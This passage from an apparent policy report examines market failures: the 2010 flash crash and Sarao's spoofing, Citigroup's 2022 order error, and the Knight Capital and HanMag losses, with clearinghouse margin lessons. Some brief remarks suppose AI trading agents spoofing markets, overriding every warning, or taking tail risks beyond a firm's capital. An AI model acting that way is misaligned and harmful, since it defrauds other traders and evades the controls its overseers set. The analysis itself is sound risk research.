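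The most detailed evidence on high-frequency traders comes from CME records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied these records for 3 to 6 May. They used the first three days to identify intermediaries, meaning accounts that traded within the day without building up large positions, so that the crash could not affect the classification. They separated the very active high-frequency traders from the other market makers and compared each group's holdings with prices, second by second.

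During the crash, the relationship between purchases and prices changed for market makers but not for high-frequency traders. Both groups bought as the price fell, but their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. That was far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000, and Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that intermediaries will take on more than they can comfortably carry only at a much lower price. The regulators' preliminary figures also suggest that traders who regularly stood ready to buy and sell partly withdrew. Six such accounts made up about 50% of trading at 2:30 p.m., 46% at the low and 41% by 3:00 p.m.

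High-frequency traders could still have made the crash worse by trading as they usually did. *The Flash Crash*, an earlier version of the paper (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their response to the selling increased volatility. This matters for testing automated traders, because a program can behave exactly as it did on quiet days and still do harm when other traders' orders have changed.

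Other researchers disagree about whether the fund company's program placed orders for immediate sale. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that it never did, which would make it an unlikely cause of a sudden fall. Menkveld and Yueshen had more direct evidence, the program's own trades, and found that half of its orders were for immediate sale. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) describes separate research by Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara that found signs of trouble in the pattern of buying and selling before the crash began.

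In April 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a day trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders without intending them to trade, so as to mislead others about supply and demand (FIA, 2015). They said that he had done this for five years, using modified commercial software and manually entered orders, and that it had contributed to the flash crash.

Sarao fought extradition but pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. Greenberg Traurig's *The US Attorney, CFTC and Navinder Sarao* (2016) says that he admitted placing large E-mini orders to give a false impression of interest. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after the government praised his cooperation. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed"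 to the crash. The guilty plea is good evidence that Sarao manipulated the market, but it doesn't show how much of that afternoon's fall he caused. Given the other selling and the shortage of buyers, his orders were probably a contributing cause at most.

Sarao's conduct, more than the fund company's sale, resembles what a misaligned AI agent might do, and margin is poorly suited to stopping it. An order that a trader cancels before it is filled never becomes a position, so the clearinghouse calculates no initial margin on it. Successful spoofing also makes money. Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing* reported that prosecutors accused Sarao of making $40 million, of which he agreed to forfeit $12.9 million.

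### Clearing members paid every margin call

No clearinghouse member missed a payment because of the crash, so no clearinghouse needed its default waterfall. CME's end-of-day calculation moved $4.07 billion from members with losses to members with gains across all the contracts it cleared, including about $2.9 billion for clients' positions. ICE Clear US, which cleared trades for another futures exchange, moved a further $750 million. The clearinghouses for shares and options demanded substantially more margin and default fund money on the morning of 7 May, and CFTC and SEC staff found that members paid all of it on time. The main difficulty was some late processing, partly because the exchanges had cancelled so many share trades.

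The timing of the crash limited the payments CME Group demanded, because most of the loss had disappeared before its end-of-day calculation. CME put the E-mini price at about 1,142 at 2:00 p.m. and 1,113 at 3:00 p.m., with a low of 1,056 in between. Someone who held a contract throughout that hour was down $4,300 at the low but only $1,450 at the end. If CME had valued positions at 2:45 p.m., it would have demanded much larger payments from people who had bought futures, and some of them might have had to sell.

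These payments protected the clearinghouse but did nothing for people who had sold at the bottom. Suppose a fund sells 75,000 E-minis at an average price of 1,095, and an investor's stop-loss order sells 100 contracts at 1,056. The settlement price that evening is 1,113. The fund pays 18 points on each contract, or $67.5 million in total. The investor has sold 57 points below the settlement price, for $285,000 less than the contracts are now worth.

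Whoever bought the investor's 100 contracts has now gained that $285,000. The fund owes the investor nothing, because its debt is to the clearinghouse and depends only on its own contracts.

A larger initial margin requirement would have helped the investor only if the fund could not afford the deposit and so sold fewer contracts. The real seller in 2010 could probably have afforded it. With 1% daily volatility, the basic formula gives initial margin of about $135 million on $4.1 billion of futures, and the seller's portfolio was worth $75 billion, according to CME Group.

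### Citigroup's mistake of 2 May 2022

Twelve years later, European shares fell in a similar way after a typing error at Citigroup's London trading business. According to the *Final Notice* (2024), in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains the fine it imposed, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

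The trader did check the size of the basket. The field that should have shown its value relied on a data feed that was down, so the system used a price of −1 instead and showed −58,000,000. This looked right to the trader, who was selling and expected to see 58 million.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning the system allowed traders to override. A final confirmation window showed a remaining value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

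| Control | Setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on each share order | $2 billion or 200 million shares | Cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Checks on entry to the execution system | Missing data or a closed market | Rejected seven orders worth $7 billion |
| Four automatic controls during selling | Included limits on price moves and the rate of orders | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
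| Warnings about size | $50 million per order, $100 million per basket | The trader overrode them |
| Hard limit on the whole basket | None in London, $4 billion in New York | Would have cancelled everything |
| Hard limit relative to a share's normal daily volume | None for this type of order, 95% for another type | Would have cancelled everything |
| Alerts to monitoring staff | Orders above $25 million | Staff did not stop the selling |

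Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on baskets since 2013, but the bank had never introduced one in London. It had also weakened an automatic control that suspended trading in a share if the price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have stopped more.

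The execution algorithm prevented much of the potential damage by spreading each order over the day. It received $189 billion of orders at 8:56 a.m. The trader noticed an unexpected and fast-growing position at 9:07 and cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of the total. One monitoring team sent its first email about the problem at 9:31.

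Within five minutes of the first sales, the MSCI index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the error, but the timing makes Citigroup's orders the most likely cause. The bank lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another £33.9 million. These fines give banks a good reason to improve their controls, but they do not compensate investors who sold during the fall. Citigroup could easily afford its losses, so margin did not limit the damage.

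The distinction between hard limits and warnings would matter even more for an AI trading agent. An agent permitted to override warnings could dismiss all 711 instantly, but a hard limit that it cannot change would still cancel the orders.

### Does it matter if prices recover?

Much of the evidence from 2010 supports the view that flash crashes do little harm because prices soon recover. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, and someone who held on to a broad range of shares lost little or nothing to the crash itself. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Many of the sellers at absurd prices were also selling borrowed shares rather than their own. These short sales made up about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 p.m. and about 90% in the next five minutes, according to CFTC and SEC staff.

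But a recovery helps only people who still own the shares or futures. The regulators found that investors had sold at a loss during the decline and that many of the most extreme trades came from retail customers' orders. The cancellations did not cover anyone who had sold at less than 60% below the earlier price. Suppose a share stood at $40 at 2:40 p.m. and returned to $40 by 3:00. An investor whose stop-loss order sold 1,000 shares at $15 got them back, but one who sold 1,000 shares at $17 was left $23,000 worse off because that trade stood.

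The regulators' summary gives no total for such losses. If just under 2% of shares traded more than 10% away from their earlier price, that would be nearly 40 million shares, including those in cancelled trades. These losses did not make the market as a whole poorer, because the buyers gained what the sellers lost, but they were a large and arbitrary transfer from people who happened to sell in those minutes.

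Cancelling trades can also make a crash worse. If a firm buys at the bottom and resells a few minutes later, the exchange may cancel its purchase but not its sale, leaving it owing shares it doesn't have. Trading firms told regulators they had considered this risk when deciding whether to keep trading on 6 May. Some buyers who could have slowed the fall may therefore have stayed away.

The harm to confidence is harder to measure. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* called the effect on ordinary investors "long-lasting and devastating", but this is difficult to separate from the effect of the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators took the damage seriously enough to introduce five-minute trading pauses for individual shares within weeks.

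Prices also may not recover quickly. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) noted that researchers had not systematically studied how prices recover after the many smaller crashes that usually affect a single share. Even a full recovery comes too late for someone who bought with borrowed money if their broker sold the position at the low because the collateral had run out.

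## Knight Capital, 2012: a faulty program whose losses fell on the firm's owners

In 2012 a programming fault cost Knight Capital, a brokerage and trading firm, almost ten times what Citigroup lost a decade later. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares and cleared most of its own trades, so its failure would have directly affected NSCC, the clearinghouse for US shares. Knight survived because its own capital and a group of outside investors covered the loss.

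### The old code on the eighth server

The fault was in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. According to the SEC's enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter added up the shares already traded for each customer and stopped Power Peg when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

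This did no harm for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a new program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote code to handle these orders, which was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once activated it. Knight began installing the code on SMARS's eight servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work.

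On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same setting started Power Peg. If a customer wanted 500 shares, the server bought 500 and then kept buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not send that information to SMARS.

In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

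### Warnings and limits that did not stop the orders

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. SMARS built up positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so it would have passed the limit almost immediately. Knight's main monitoring program showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

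Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC found that Knight had missed an earlier opportunity to improve its controls. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send faulty orders. In later reviews, it did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A control that compared the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it could have revealed the problem quickly, even if no one understood the cause.

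Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market (SEC, 2013).

### The loss and who bore it

When the orders stopped, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Popper (2012) reported that the next day Knight announced a $440 million loss from selling off these positions. Knight Capital Group's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2012), confirms that it had traded out of the entire position but does not name the buyers. The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million, and Knight Capital Group reported $461.1 million including related costs.

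Most of the loss probably came from buying at high prices, selling at low ones, and then reversing billions of dollars of trades in a hurry. A general fall in share prices cannot explain much of it, because the long and short positions nearly balanced, and a 1% move across the whole market would have changed their combined value by only about $3.5 million. Initial margin does not cover losses incurred in executing trades.

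Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of these, it accounted for more than half of trading and the price moved by over 10%. The SEC found that some other traders received worse prices because of the error and some received better ones. As in the flash crash, margin did not compensate those who lost. Knight's chief executive said that "we did not harm individual investors", according to InvestmentNews' *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers*. That may be true of the customers whose orders Knight was handling.

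### What NSCC required of Knight

According to a 2016 SEC notice, before NSCC changed its rules, margin was due by 10:00 a.m., as it is today, but NSCC guaranteed most trades only from midnight at the end of the day after the trade. The notice lists no change to the timing of the guarantee after 2001, so the same timetable probably applied in 2012, when share trades took three business days to settle.

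| Date in August 2012 | Events at Knight | NSCC's normal timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 1 | SMARS makes over 4 million trades from 9:30 to about 10:15 a.m. | Collects margin at 10:00 a.m. on Tuesday's closing positions |
| Thursday 2 | Knight announces a $440 million loss | Collects margin on Wednesday's closing positions at 10:00 a.m. and guarantees Wednesday's trades at midnight |
| Friday 3 | Knight reportedly obtains credit to operate for the day | Collects margin on Thursday's closing positions |
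| Monday 6 | Investors provide $400 million | Wednesday's trades settle |

Wednesday's regular payment was therefore due during the malfunction but did not reflect it. Thursday's may have been very large, because NSCC's formula included losses already made on unsettled trades as well as a charge for volatility. However, any positions that Knight had closed on Wednesday would have reduced the volatility charge.

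NSCC could also ask for more than the regular amount. Seven months before the error, *Clearing Thrust Into Spotlight* (Flanagan, 2012) reported a statement by DTCC, NSCC's parent company, that required collateral could vary during the day with trading volume, volatility and DTCC's view of a member's risk of default. A 2012 SEC notice described another rule, which allowed an extra charge when a member's margin requirement exceeded its spare regulatory capital. Knight could easily have met that condition, because its requirement was probably rising while its capital fell.

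The amount NSCC demanded is not public. Knight Capital Group disclosed that its clearing organisations raised their margin requirements after the loss, but gave no amounts. Neither its quarterly report nor the SEC's order shows whether NSCC made a special call on Wednesday.

Even a very fast margin call would not have stopped the orders. If NSCC had noticed the problem at 9:31 a.m. and given Knight an hour to pay, as it normally does today, the money would have been due at 10:31, about a quarter of an hour after SMARS stopped trading. The collateral protected Knight's counterparties, but they still bore the risk that Knight would fail until NSCC's guarantee began at midnight on Thursday, more than 38 hours after the first faulty trade.

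In 2016 NSCC proposed closing this gap by guaranteeing trades as soon as it had validated them. This would help counterparties, but it would also make NSCC responsible for a runaway program's trades before it had collected margin on them. To cover that risk, NSCC proposed an additional margin charge based on changes in each member's positions over the previous 100 days. Such a charge would have been a poor guide to Knight's risk on 1 August, because the previous 100 days probably included nothing like that morning.

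### The rescue

Knight had sold the unwanted shares, but it still had to persuade lenders and customers that it would survive. On Friday it obtained a credit line that let it operate for the day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital reportedly gets lifeline for the day* (2012). On Monday, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced $400 million from a group that included Jefferies, Blackstone, GETCO, Stephens, Stifel and TD Ameritrade. Some of these firms had business reasons to help, such as TD Ameritrade, which sent its customers' orders to Knight.

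The investors received preferred shares that they could convert into about 267 million ordinary shares, or 73% of the company. They paid the equivalent of $1.50 per ordinary share, compared with a market price of about $4 on Friday. The existing shareholders' stake fell to 27%. New York Stock Exchange rules would normally have required a shareholder vote, but Knight used an exception for companies that would be in serious danger if they waited for one (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

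Knight's shares had already lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Knight gets a boost, helped by loyal clients*. The fall of roughly $750 million was considerably larger than the trading loss, presumably because investors also expected Knight to lose business or fail. Some customers left, at least for a while. *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012) reported that volume on one of Knight's trading systems fell 44% in August. In July 2013 Knight merged with GETCO, one of its rescuers.

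Knight's owners stood to lose far more from a faulty program than from any fine. Yet the firm had not connected a $2 million limit to its order system or asked a second technician to check an installation. A firm that bears its own losses may still not be careful enough when its managers do not realise that a particular system is dangerous.

### How close Knight came to default

Knight kept meeting its obligations, so NSCC did not use its default waterfall. Knight Capital Group reported that it was still in good standing with DTCC's clearing subsidiaries and OCC, the options clearinghouse. But its accounts for 30 June, a month before the error, suggest the margin of safety was small.

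| Knight's resources on 30 June 2012 | Amount | $460 million loss as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' equity | $1,497 million | 31% |
| Equity without goodwill and other intangible assets | $1,064 million | 43% |
| Cash and cash equivalents | $365 million | 126% |
| Regulatory capital of its two main US brokers | $292 million | 158% |

The first two rows show that Knight could bear the loss and still own more than it owed, but it had difficulty finding cash quickly enough. With its cash and an unused $200 million credit line, it could in principle have paid the whole $460 million and had about $105 million left. That would have been little protection, because Knight depended on short-term borrowing, and its clearing organisations were demanding more margin while its lenders were cutting credit. Knight told the New York Stock Exchange that it might lose the daily funding it needed for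 routine operations.

Knight had tested whether it could survive a two-week cash shortage with unexpected margin requirements and operational failures, and it passed throughout the second quarter of 2012. A few weeks later it needed a rescue within three business days. Either the scenario was too mild or Knight had overestimated how much its lenders would keep providing.

Knight Capital Group stated that its brokers complied fully with their capital requirements at all times, while the SEC referred to "significant net capital problems" at Knight. Both could be true if the parent company moved money into its American broker in time. The two brokers in the table, which had merged at the end of June, did not have enough combined capital to absorb the loss without help.

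Without the $400 million, Knight could plausibly have defaulted within days. Even then, the other members of NSCC might not have had to pay. Knight had already closed the accidental positions, so NSCC would have had to cover what Knight still owed on them and the cost of winding up its ordinary trades. Knight's margin might have covered both. The following year, the South Korean brokerage HanMag Securities had no such rescue, and its losses reached other members of its clearinghouse.

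### NSCC's alerts for runaway trading

After Knight's failure, exchanges, brokers and clearing organisations formed a working group on technology errors. One result was Limit Monitoring, a tool NSCC introduced in 2014. According to DTCC's *Market Structure Risk Controls*, the tool compared members' trades with preset limits in near real time and alerted them to unusual activity. Such an alert might have helped Knight's staff recognise how serious the problem was, but the tool could not block orders, and NSCC left members to decide how to respond.

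NSCC (2024) proposed to close Limit Monitoring. It said most members did not use the tool or rely on it much, partly because exchanges and brokers had developed other controls. NSCC did not use Limit Monitoring to manage its own risk either.

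## HanMag Securities, 2013: a faulty program whose losses reached other members

HanMag Securities was a small South Korean futures broker with 20 billion won (about $19 million) of equity. On 12 December 2013 its options program lost 46.2 billion won in 143 seconds, according to Song (2014), in *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures*. Unlike Knight Capital, HanMag found no investors to cover its error, and most of its loss fell on the other members of the clearinghouse run by the Korea Exchange (KRX). As of late 2022, HanMag's was the only default in which KRX had used the money it holds for such losses, its chairman told Kwon, in *Son Byung-du, Exchange Chairman*.

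### A zero in the settings

HanMag traded options on the KOSPI 200, an index of 200 large Korean companies. A call option pays out if the index ends above a set level, called the exercise price, and a put option pays out if it ends below. HanMag used software licensed from Wise System Trading, and a Wise employee entered the settings.

The most reliable account of the error is the Supreme Court of Korea's *2017다227264 부당이득금* (2023), a judgment in a later lawsuit over the gains. To calculate interest, the software needed the number of days until the options expired, divided by 365. Before the market opened on 12 December, the employee entered that number divided by zero instead.

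The software normally used interest rates and the current index level to set a "box", the highest price at which it would buy an option and the lowest at which it would sell one. Within those limits, it checked recent trades and the best available quotes, and sent an order when it calculated a profit. HanMag's bankruptcy trustee told the court that the zero prevented the software from setting the box. The software then followed other traders' prices, however high or low they went.

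Asia Economy's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing* gives an example of the program's faulty prices. Just after the market opened, a trader could sell a call with an exercise price of 225 for 32.5 points or buy it for 34.55. HanMag's program offered to sell it for 0.51 points, 98% below the market price, or to buy it for 62.65, 81% above the market price.

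The program made about 39,000 trades before it stopped, according to PostTrade 360 (2025), which reported a conference talk by Sang Uk Park, a KRX executive. That is about 270 trades a second.

A person made one typing error, and the program turned it into thousands of bad trades. Some press accounts describe a different error. Yoon wrote in *KRX to cancel 'fat finger' trading errors* that an employee "wrongly exercised options" at prices far from the market's. Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds* describes an employee placing the orders by mistake. From outside, someone could also have appeared to confuse buying with selling, because HanMag was selling at very low prices and buying at very high ones. But a person can't type 270 orders a second, and the court had examined the evidence.

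### Why initial margin gave little protection

HanMag did not have to deposit any margin before it traded. KRX's *Deposit of Margin* describes the exchange's older arrangements, under which ordinary customers had to give their broker margin before placing an order, but brokers trading as members of KRX could wait until 11:00 a.m. the next day. If the same timetable applied in 2013, HanMag's margin was due about a day after its program had lost more than twice the firm's capital.

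Collecting initial margin earlier would not have solved the problem, because initial margin does not cover a loss at execution. The December options that HanMag traded also expired that same day, December 12, 2013, because KOSPI 200 options expire on the second Thursday of the month. KRX therefore had no position left to close and could only collect the debt.

The rule for ordinary customers would probably have worked better, because a customer who must pay for an option in advance can't overpay by more than the money in the account. If KRX had applied a similar check to HanMag's own orders, the program would have run out of money much sooner. Park also acknowledged that KRX's margin calculations at the time were crude and did not distinguish properly between securities and derivatives.

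### Whose money paid the debt

HanMag asked KRX to delay settlement because the trades were a mistake. KRX refused and the next day paid the winning side in full. KRX's *Procedures for Handling Settlement Defaults in Securities and Derivatives Markets* requires the exchange to settle a defaulting member's trades and then lets it claim the money back from that member.

Yoon wrote that KRX covered the loss from its own emergency reserves, but *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* reported that the exchange paid nothing and all the members lost part of their default fund contributions. KRX's own documents support the report that members paid.

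KRX calls its default fund the joint compensation fund and keeps it separate from its own assets, according to KRX's *Settlement Resources*. Under the older rules, KRX used the defaulter's money first, then the other members' contributions to the fund, and its own assets last. The fund for futures and options could hold up to 100 billion won. KRX later sued for 41.1 billion won, the amount it had paid on HanMag's behalf minus HanMag's own contribution to the fund. The other members' contributions would have covered that amount, so KRX did not have to use its own money. Yoon's mistake is understandable, because KRX held the fund and made the payments.

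| Layer under the 2013 rules | Whose money | Approximate amount used |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and deposits by the defaulter | HanMag | 5 billion won |
| Joint compensation fund | Other members | 41 billion won |
| Reserves and other assets of the exchange | KRX | None |

The first amount is an estimate, obtained by subtracting KRX's claim from HanMag's total loss.

KRX could easily have afforded to cover the shortfall. ISDA's *Review of clearing house risk management procedures* (2014), a letter to the exchange, put KRX's available capital and reserves at about 405 billion won, almost ten times that amount. Instead, according to Song, many large foreign banks and brokers unexpectedly had to bear part of the loss. *Korea trading error prompts global clearing house review* reported that KRX then asked the surviving members to top up the fund.

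Little of this money came back. A court declared HanMag bankrupt in February 2015, and more than ten years later its trustee had 3.4 billion won to distribute, all of which went to KRX, whose claim ranked first. HanMag's other creditors, including staff with unpaid wages, were owed 2.4 billion won and received nothing (as Bizhankook reported).

Every trader on the winning side received its money, and the default did not spread. But most of the cost fell on firms that had no power to inspect HanMag's software.

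### An owner cannot lose more than it has

Because of limited liability, HanMag's shareholders could lose the 20 billion won they had at stake but did not have to pay the company's remaining debts, so at least 26 billion won of the loss was certain to fall on others. Others lost more than that, because HanMag's own payments and deposits, together with the final distribution to KRX, came to only about 8.5 billion won. Equity in a company's accounts is much less useful to a clearinghouse than collateral the clearinghouse already holds.

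This weakens the owners' reason to prevent an accident. Suppose a firm's trading program has a 5% chance each year of an error that costs 46 billion won, and a control costing 800 million won a year would halve that chance. The control is worth buying, because it prevents an average of 1.15 billion won of losses a year. But if the firm has only 20 billion won of capital, its owners can lose no more than that, so the control saves them an average of just 500 million won a year, less than it costs. If earlier losses have reduced the capital to 5 billion won, it saves them only 125 million.

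Park's account suggests that HanMag was in something like this position. Its capital was impaired, and senior managers were encouraging traders to maximise profit at the expense of the firm's risk policy. It was also one of the few participants without an automated kill switch. But Park works for the exchange, which has an interest in stressing HanMag's failings. Managers may not have known that one wrong setting could remove every price limit, which would be a simpler explanation for the missing safeguards. Knight's controls also failed, although its shareholders had far more to lose.

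Limited liability would still be a problem with an AI trading agent that did exactly what its owner wanted. An agent that maximises the profit of a thinly capitalised firm has no more reason than the firm's owners to avoid losses beyond the firm's capital. It might even choose trades that usually make a little money and occasionally lose far more than the firm has. Requiring more capital, or collateral before each trade, would help, but making the agent more obedient would not.

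### The attempts to recover the gains

Other traders gained what HanMag lost, so the simplest remedy was to ask them to return the money. Most of the firms that had profited did. The main exception was Cassia Capital, which kept about 36 billion won, or 78% of HanMag's total loss. The Supreme Court of Korea identified Cassia as a Singapore company, though press reports often call it a US hedge fund.

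The Korea Deposit Insurance Corporation, a public body that became HanMag's bankruptcy trustee, continued a lawsuit to recover 10 billion won of Cassia's gains. Korean law lets someone cancel a contract they made because of an important mistake. If they were grossly negligent in making the mistake, they can cancel only if the other side knew about it and exploited it.

The courts found that HanMag had been grossly negligent. It had a duty to check its orders before sending them to the exchange. The law also allowed it to delegate price quoting only to a licensed dealer, but it had let a software company's employee enter numbers that affected its quotes.

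The case therefore depended on what Cassia knew. Cassia had placed about 100 orders at prices so low that nobody would sensibly accept them. The trustee argued that these were a trap, calling them "predatory orders" that could make money only from someone else's error.

The courts were not persuaded. Cassia had placed many of the orders before the market opened, so those could not have been reactions to HanMag's trades. It had apparently used a similar program to place the rest. It had quoted prices the same way before and after that day, and many of its trades with HanMag were close to the options' expected value. Cassia said its orders were part of a strategy for limiting losses when prices moved sharply and unexpectedly.

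On 27 April 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Cassia. It held that an unusual price does not by itself prove that the other side knew of a mistake and exploited it. Courts must also consider how the market sets prices, what traders normally do, and who placed their orders first. A court official told Asia Economy that this was the first ruling to set a standard for such cases in derivatives trading.

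The ruling is reasonable, but it makes gains from a program's error hard to recover when another program is on the winning side. A person who sees a call worth 32 points on sale for half a point will probably suspect a mistake, but a program with orders already waiting will buy it, and its owner may not learn of the trade until later. The same difficulty would arise with most errors by AI agents in fast markets.

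KRX's lawsuit ended on the same day. The Supreme Court upheld its claim for 41.1 billion won and rejected the trustee's counterclaim for 6 billion won over KRX's allegedly negligent supervision of the market. The two cases had lasted more than nine years. If the trustee had recovered money from Cassia, KRX would probably have received much of it, because its claim ranked ahead of those of other creditors.

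### Price limits, cancelled trades and a kill switch

Korean regulators moved much faster than the courts. In January 2014 the Financial Services Commission (FSC) and other authorities announced the *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions*. According to the plan, algorithms accounted for about 40% of trading in KOSPI 200 options. Korea already had daily price limits and circuit breakers, but the FSC acknowledged that these had not dealt well with sudden price movements.

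The main reform limited how far an order's price could be from the last trade. From 15 September 2014, according to Song, KRX could reject futures and options orders priced outside a range that varied from 1% to 5%. This would have blocked the most damaging kind of order HanMag sent. If the last trade in a call was at 33 points, a 5% limit would reject any offer to sell below 31.35.

The limit moves with the last trade, so it slows a runaway program but doesn't set a fixed price floor. A program that keeps selling at the bottom of a 5% range, and finds a buyer each time, can halve the price in 14 trades. HanMag's program averaged 270 trades a second, although it spread them over many options.

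The FSC also planned to let KRX cancel trades that threatened settlement. In 2013 a derivatives trade could be corrected only if both sides agreed, so Cassia could refuse. The FSC wanted to charge the firm that made the error a punitive fee, presumably so that firms would not rely on cancellation as free protection against their mistakes. Yoon reported that, for derivatives, the relief scheme applied to errors that cost 10 billion won or more.

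Cancellation would have removed all of HanMag's debt, and its loss would easily have met the threshold. But a broker with 5 billion won of capital that lost 9 billion would fail, and its loss would be too small to qualify for cancellation.

KRX's kill switch, introduced by August 2014, cancels all of an account's waiting orders and blocks new ones. It works only for accounts a member has registered for algorithmic trading, and only when the member asks. If HanMag's losses built up evenly, they exceeded its capital after 62 seconds. To use such a switch in time, its staff would have had to notice the problem and contact the exchange within about a minute. The switch would not have reversed trades already made.

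In November 2014 the exchange issued its *알고리즘거래 위험관리 가이드라인*, a guideline on managing the risks of algorithmic trading. It concluded that thorough internal controls would have prevented most recent Korean accidents or greatly reduced the losses. Under the guideline, members should check inputs for errors, which might have caught HanMag's zero. They should also limit the value and number of orders, review those limits against the trader's financial strength, and reject excess orders automatically because people cannot cancel them fast enough. A new program should start with small orders while its developers and traders watch together.

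These are sensible precautions, but the guideline only recommends them. It also defines algorithmic trading as automated trading under rules fixed in advance. An AI trading agent that makes up its own strategy does not clearly fit that definition, so its account might not be registered for the kill switch. KRX could easily fix this by defining algorithmic trading as trading in which orders are placed without a person approving each one.

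### Changing who pays first

HanMag's default worried clearing members well beyond Korea because the failure of a firm worth about $20 million had cost some of the largest banks money. The banks had not expected to pay before the exchange did. FIA planned to review the waterfall at every clearinghouse in the world.

In March 2014, ISDA asked KRX to use some of its own capital to cover default losses before drawing on the members' contributions. KRX already did this in its clearing service for privately negotiated derivatives. ISDA also wanted the exchange's share to grow with the risk it cleared, and pointed to Singapore, where the regulator required a clearinghouse to contribute 25% of the size of its default fund.

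KRX has since changed the order.

| Step | Older order | Current order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The defaulter's money | The defaulter's money |
| 2 | Other members' fund contributions | Part of KRX's settlement reserve |
| 3 | KRX's reserve and other assets | Other members' fund contributions |
| 4 | | The rest of KRX's settlement reserve |
| 5 | | Further calls on members, up to 100% of their basic contributions |
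| 6 | | KRX's credit lines and other assets |

KRX's *Sequence of Use of Settlement Resources* gives the current order. Kwon reported that the joint compensation fund also grew, from 200 billion won in 2011 to about 2.4 trillion in late 2022, and KRX's settlement reserve from 100 billion to 450 billion. A loss the size of HanMag's would now cost other members less, and perhaps nothing, depending on how much of the reserve KRX uses at step 2.

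In its letter, ISDA also identified a weakness in how KRX calculated contributions to the fund, which for derivatives depended on each member's average daily margin. A firm that traded heavily all day but closed its positions by evening needed little margin, so it paid little into the fund despite the risk it created during the day. ISDA suggested taking trading volume into account. That would also make sense for a firm running fast AI agents, although volume alone is a poor measure of how well the firm controls them.

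Some of ISDA's other requests would have limited what its own members might have to pay. It wanted a clear maximum on each clearinghouse member's liability and objected that a firm needed the KRX board's approval to leave. Those requests are fair, but they would not prevent another loss like HanMag's. ISDA's most useful proposal was for KRX to automatically reject trades that exceeded a member's financial capacity. It did not insist that every member deposit initial margin before trading, because opinions in the industry differed, but it suggested requiring immediate payment from any member likely to exceed its limits.

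Park accepted much of this criticism in his 2025 conference talk. PostTrade 360 reported him as saying that the clearinghouse had needed better risk management as well as better behaviour from HanMag, and that clearinghouses can have the wrong incentives. Under the 2013 rules, for example, KRX let members trade before depositing margin, but its own money was at risk only after the other members' fund had run out.

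## Nasdaq Clearing, 2018: a position whose risk the margin model understated

HanMag's program ran up its debt before the exchange had collected margin on the trades. Einar Aas, an experienced Norwegian electricity trader, built his position deliberately over several months and paid every margin call in the week before his default in September 2018. His loss still exceeded his collateral by €114 million because his clearinghouse, Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden, had asked for too little. The case therefore bears on AI agents that work as designed and stay within their margin limits.

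### A bet on the gap between two electricity prices

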